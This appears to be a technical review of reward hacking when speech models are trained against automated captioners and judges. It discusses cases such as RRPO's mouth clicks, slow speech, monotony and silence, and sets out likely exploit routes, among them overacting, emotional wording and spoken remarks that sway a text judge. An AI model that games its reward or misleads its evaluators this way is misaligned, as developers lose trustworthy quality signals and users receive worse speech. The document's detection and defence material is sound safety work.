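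*Beyond Speech Captions* (2026) trains a text model to write style instructions for a speech synthesiser. The reward for an instruction rises with the probability that the synthesiser, given that instruction, assigns to the real recording of the line. The instructions remain readable and captioner errors can't distort the training, but the method needs a recording of each line spoken well. Such recordings are scarce for replies to anxious, sarcastic or very young users, which was the reason for training on a judge's scores.

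## Speech models that learn to please the captioner

A captioner's test accuracy measures how well it labels the recordings in the test set. Reinforcement learning changes the mix of recordings it has to label, because the speech model produces more of whatever scored well. If the captioner overrates a rare kind of voice, the error barely lowers its test accuracy, but training can make that voice common.

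In an invented example, a text judge scores reply B to the user with the interview. It gives the reply 5 points when the captioner tags the voice "warm" and 3 when the tag is "neutral".

| Voice | Tagged "warm" | Tagged "neutral" | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural and warm | 60% | 40% | 4.2 |
| Exaggerated | 90% | 10% | 4.8 |

Training therefore favours exaggeration, even if every listener prefers the natural voice.

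### Why training finds errors that testing misses

Suppose that before training, 2% of the speech model's replies are exaggerated and sound false to listeners, while the rest are natural and warm. In a test of 1,000 replies, the captioner would wrongly tag 18 of the 20 exaggerated ones "warm" and 392 of the 980 natural ones "neutral". The developer would probably conclude that the captioner uses "warm" too sparingly and overlook the 18 exaggerated replies.

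If training maximises the average reward minus a drift penalty with weight β, the ideal result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β)

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving reply y, and r(y) is the reward. The gap of 0.6 points multiplies the odds of an exaggerated reply by exp(0.6 / β). With β at 0.3, the share of exaggerated replies rises from 2% to 13%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 89%, and about 80% of all replies are then exaggerated voices with a "warm" tag. (These weights aren't comparable with the 0.2 in ParaS2SAlign, because GRPO rescales the scores.)

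Training also involves far more replies than a test does. At its largest, ParaS2SAlign uses 100,000 prompts with eight replies to each, or 800,000 replies in total. If one reply in 10,000 contains a sound that fools the captioner, training would include about 80 of them, but a test of 1,000 replies would probably include none.

### Routes to an undeserved score

| Route | What it could look like in reply B | Status |
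|---|---|---|
| Acoustic artefacts | A click or harsh consonant changes the emotion label | Observed in speech synthesis |
| Overacting | The voice is syrupy whatever the user's mood | Argued |
| Emotional wording | The reply adds "I'm so, so sorry" in a flat voice, and the captioner writes "sympathetic" | Argued |
| Remarks about the voice | The reply includes "I'm saying this gently", and the judge believes it | Argued; related tricks observed in written dialogue |
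| Neglect of what the reward leaves out | The voice earns its "warm" tag but becomes slow or monotonous | Observed in speech synthesis |

### RRPO: clicks that raised an emotion score

The clearest case of artefacts comes from Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*. They trained CosyVoice2, a speech synthesiser, to express a requested emotion, with an emotion classifier supplying the reward. An existing method, DiffRO, calculates directly how to change the synthesiser's weights θ to raise the reward R for the generated speech τ:

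∇R = (∂R / ∂τ) · (∂τ / ∂θ)

The first factor gives the effect of each small change in the speech on the classifier's score, and the second gives the effect of each of the synthesiser's weights on the speech. Training can therefore follow the gradient straight to a flaw in the classifier instead of finding it by chance.

With DiffRO, the synthesiser learned to add unnatural mouth clicks and harsh plosives (sounds such as "p" and "t"). These raised the reward but made the speech worse. The researchers responded by fine-tuning the classifier on 10,000 Mandarin clips of one man expressing five emotions, with three techniques to make it harder to fool:

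1. **Label smoothing.** The target for the correct emotion is 0.92 instead of 1, and the target for each of the others is 0.02 instead of 0. This discourages extreme confidence.
2. **Energy-adaptive mixup.** A program overlays part of one clip on another and mixes their labels according to the length and loudness of the added part. The classifier learns to change its scores gradually, so a brief sound should have less effect.
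3. **Adversarial training.** A program finds the small change to the classifier's internal representation that would increase its error most, then trains it to give the right answer despite that change.

RRPO is the same training method with the more robust classifier. Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated samples from 50 test sentences on a scale of 1 to 5, scoring emotion and naturalness separately. The table includes 95% confidence intervals.

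| System | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| After DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| After RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

DiffRO scored 0.13 higher than ordinary fine-tuning on emotion but 0.11 lower on naturalness. The average of the two scores is almost the same for both methods (3.63 for DiffRO and 3.62 for fine-tuning), so a single overall rating could have hidden the drop in naturalness.

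The drop in naturalness is small enough to be chance. The clicks are more direct evidence of exploitation, although the paper doesn't report how often they occurred. RRPO's 0.20 lead over DiffRO on naturalness is less likely to be chance.

The three techniques may not account for all of the improvement, because the paper doesn't make clear whether DiffRO's classifier was also fine-tuned on the 10,000 clips. If it wasn't, some of the improvement could come from the extra data.

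The researchers also tested the classifiers on other collections of emotional speech, where accuracy rose from 66.0% to 68.0% on IEMOCAP, from 50.9% to 54.8% on MER2023 and from 64.4% to 81.7% on ESD. The researchers take this as a sign of resistance to exploitation, but ordinary emotional recordings don't contain sounds that a speech model has learned to produce to raise its score. Longer training might still expose new weaknesses.

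### Losing whatever the reward leaves out

ByteDance's *Seed-TTS* (2024) reported an earlier case in which the reward combined word accuracy with similarity to a reference voice. The synthesiser tended to speak more slowly and clearly, which helped the speech recogniser but sounded less natural. Careful tuning limited this effect. Listeners preferred the final version in 44.1% of comparisons and the untrained one in 30.9%.

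ByteDance trained another version to raise an emotion classifier's accuracy, which rose from an average of 39% to 83% across four emotions. But the evaluation also used a classifier, and the report gives no listening test for this version, so the voice may have become more expressive or only easier to classify.

*No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) found a stronger effect with GRPO. Rewards based on transcription produced the fewest character errors of any version tested, but the pitch became more monotonous and listeners found the speech unnatural. Adding a reward for voice similarity often kept the model from stopping at the end of the text. *EmphTTS* (2026) adds a reward for emphasis to counter the monotony.

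Rewarding a speech synthesiser only for emotion can make it get more words wrong. In *HPRO*, Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a synthesiser on emotion rewards, both with and without rewards for correct content. Word errors were 4.0% with both kinds of reward and 13.6% with emotion rewards alone. Similarity to the target emotion, measured with an outside model, was also lower without the content rewards (0.584 against 0.672), although the garbled speech may have affected that measurement.

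A conversational model can fail by saying nothing. In *SteerDuplex*, Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a full-duplex model on different rewards, then sampled 96 outputs from each. A text rubric scored transcripts, and an audio rubric compared the delivery with a reference clip.

| Reward | Empty outputs, of 96 | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Text rubric only | 47 | 0.055 |
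| Audio rubric only | 41 | 0.000 |
| Audio quality only | 41 | 0.000 |
| Promptness only | 25 | 0.000 |
| All of these and others combined | 4 | 0.371 |

The researchers don't report how many outputs were empty before this training, so the table shows that the single rewards failed to prevent silence, but not whether they caused it. A silent model could also earn credit for giving way to an interruption, until the researchers required it to have been speaking beforehand.

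### Overacting and persuasive words

The evidence for overacting is only indirect. In Nie and colleagues' listening test, a synthesiser called IndexTTS2 scored highest for emotion (3.69) and lowest for naturalness (4.03). The researchers describe its emotion as too intense and stereotyped, which they attribute to its design, not to training on a captioner's score. The differences between systems were also small. Still, the result suggests that listeners who rate only emotion may also favour an exaggerated voice.

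A conversational model can earn a better caption by changing its words, unlike the synthesisers in these studies, which read fixed text. PolyTone training doesn't fully protect against this in ParaS2S, because Yang and colleagues applied it to the captioners for the user's speech. The reply's tone description comes from AudioReasoner, which they only prompted to ignore the words, so the speech model controls the input to the less protected captioner.

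This route would also be hard to notice. Sympathetic words often deserve a higher score, so a model that uses them to mislead the captioner may seem to be getting more considerate.

A spoken remark such as "I'm saying this gently" reaches the judge through the transcript, so it bypasses the captioner. A reply could also contain the spoken word "laughs", which might look like an event tag in the transcript.

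No speech study here reports a model learning such remarks, but models do learn to exploit text judges. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models on scores from a small language model. The models learned to write very long replies, reaffirm details needlessly, repeat recent turns word for word and offer several alternative lines in parentheses. A speech model could learn all of these habits except the last, since speech has no parentheses.

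### What carries over to a text judge

RRPO's exploit depended on a gradient passing from the classifier to the speech model. An enriched-transcript pipeline blocks that path because the captioner turns the sound into words before the judge gives a score, and the speech model receives only that score.

Training needs only a score to find the scorer's mistakes by trial and error. The methods that led to slow speech in Seed-TTS and monotonous pitch in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* both work this way, as did the training that taught Lian and colleagues' captioner to list extra emotions.

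The likely exploits are different, though, because trial and error can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. Slow, exaggerated or wordy replies are therefore more likely than a finely tuned click. Written captions also hide small changes. A slightly harsher "t" doesn't affect the reward unless it changes the caption, but if it changes "neutral" to "warm", the reward jumps by two points.

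No published study appears to have deliberately tested whether speech models exploit a reward based on full enriched transcripts of their conversational replies. ParaS2SAlign comes closest, because outside listeners also rated its trained model, but the researchers didn't look for specific exploits and the reward came from a distilled audio model.

*Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another closely related system, a speech synthesiser. A captioner transcribes each output with tags such as "[angry]" and "[prolonged laugh]", and the reward falls if a requested tag is missing. The full reward also includes scores for sound quality and voice similarity.

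The report calls this design "anti-hacking" and cites the steady rise in reward as evidence that it works. But the reward would also rise if the synthesiser were exploiting the captioner. The same captioner labelled the data for the synthesiser's initial training, so any systematic mistakes it makes could affect both stages.

### Defences and their limits

**A second captioner kept out of training.** If an exploit depends on one captioner's errors, another captioner should be less impressed by it. Suppose a second captioner tags the natural voice "warm" 65% of the time and the exaggerated one 70%, and listeners give the two voices 4.5 and 3.5. If training raises the share of exaggerated replies from 2% to 89%, the average scores change as follows:

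| Source of the score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the training captioner | 4.21 | 4.74 |
| Judge with the second captioner | 4.30 | 4.39 |
| Listeners | 4.48 | 3.61 |

Checking with the second captioner shows that most of the gain is doubtful, but it doesn't show the harm, because this captioner is also slightly biased toward exaggeration. Two captioners that both rely on words would share an even larger error. A developer who repeatedly picks the model version that scores highest with the second captioner also starts to optimise for that captioner's mistakes.

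A second judge can help in the same way. The exploits in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that wasn't used in the training. Tyagi and colleagues had two language models score the same conversations before and after their first stage of reinforcement learning. Scores from Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had also supplied part of the reward, rose by 0.057 on a five-point scale. Scores from GPT-5.4 mini, which had not, fell by 0.058. These differences are small, and after the second stage both judges' scores showed a slight decline, but the first result shows why the training judge shouldn't be the only evaluator.

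**Same-words tests.** A developer can have a synthesiser read the trained model's replies in a flat voice, then score them again. If the captioner still describes the tone as favourably, it is probably reacting to the words. The opposite test keeps the wording from before training and uses the trained model's delivery.

*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* applies the same principle by using identically worded training pairs, but these don't protect against artefacts or overacting.

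**A separate quality score.** Many systems add rewards for clear words, sound quality or a consistent voice. *GLM-TTS Technical Report* (2025) combines rewards for character accuracy, voice similarity, emotion and laughter, and credits the combination with resolving the reward hacking of earlier systems. But if the program simply adds the scores, a high emotion score can make up for a poor quality score.

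*AuK Technical Report* (2026) avoids a similar trade-off by comparing voice similarity only among outputs with no word errors. A text judge's reward could likewise count tone only for replies that pass a check on their words and sound.

Such checks can miss problems too. Nie and colleagues' synthesiser with 13.6% word errors scored 3.59 on DNSMOS, an automatic quality score, about the same as speech reconstructed from human recordings (3.58), so DNSMOS would not have caught the garbled words. An exaggerated voice can also be perfectly clear. Tyagi and colleagues point out that when the program normalises each score separately, a quality score that is the same for every reply in a group can't counteract the other scores.

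A drift penalty slows exploitation but doesn't separate exploits from real improvements. In the formula above, a voice that is truly 0.6 points better gets the same boost as one that gains 0.6 points only by fooling the captioner. A short click may also add less to the penalty than a warmer delivery does, because the click changes only a few audio tokens while the delivery changes the whole reply.

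**Regular human listening** is the only one of these defences that measures what listeners prefer, but small samples miss rare faults. If 1% of replies contain a click, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none. The developer should therefore also have people listen to the highest-scoring replies and those on which the captioners disagree.

Blind comparisons between the trained model and the original are also useful. *WavAlign*, which warns that preference training can make a model's sound drift, had three raters compare 80 pairs of replies. They preferred the trained model on naturalness in 66.2% of cases and the original in 20.0%. Smaller preferences take more comparisons to detect. If people favour one model 60% of the time, a developer needs about 200 independent comparisons, not counting ties, for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

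Listeners may miss overacting in short clips. An overly sweet voice that is pleasant at first can become irritating by the tenth reply, so some listeners should hear whole conversations.

### Warning signs to log

| Sign | What it may indicate | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while listener ratings stay flat or fall | Any kind of exploitation | Listeners' scores were already near the top of the scale |
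| Scores rise much faster with the training captioner than with the second one | The model is exploiting errors specific to the training captioner | The second captioner is less sensitive |
| Nearly every reply gets the same tone description, whatever the user's mood | Overacting or emotional wording | Most of the prompts come from upset users |
| Pitch variation, speaking rate or the number of clicks keeps moving in one direction | Artefacts or neglect of natural delivery | The model is correcting an earlier fault |
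| Word errors, empty replies or unfinished replies increase | Neglect of content | The recogniser has trouble with more expressive speech, which could explain the word errors |
| Replies contain more emotion words or remarks about their own tone | Exploitation through wording | The replies are more sympathetic |
| The score barely falls when a flat voice reads the same reply | The reward depends on words more than delivery | The rubric gives most of its points for words |

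The developer should log each part of the reward separately, because a rising total can hide a decline in one part. In Tyagi and colleagues' second stage, the reward for handling interruptions rose from 0.450 to 0.793 as training continued. Meanwhile, the time the model kept talking after a user's "mm-hm" fell from 3.2 to 2.0 seconds, below the 2.6 seconds measured before any reinforcement learning. The model was learning to stop talking even when the user only wanted to show they were listening.

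When several signs appear together, the developer can return to an earlier version of the speech model, have people label the suspicious replies and retrain the captioner on them. One repair may not be enough. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, filters and a length-based reward stopped some of the simpler exploits, but the models then learned others.
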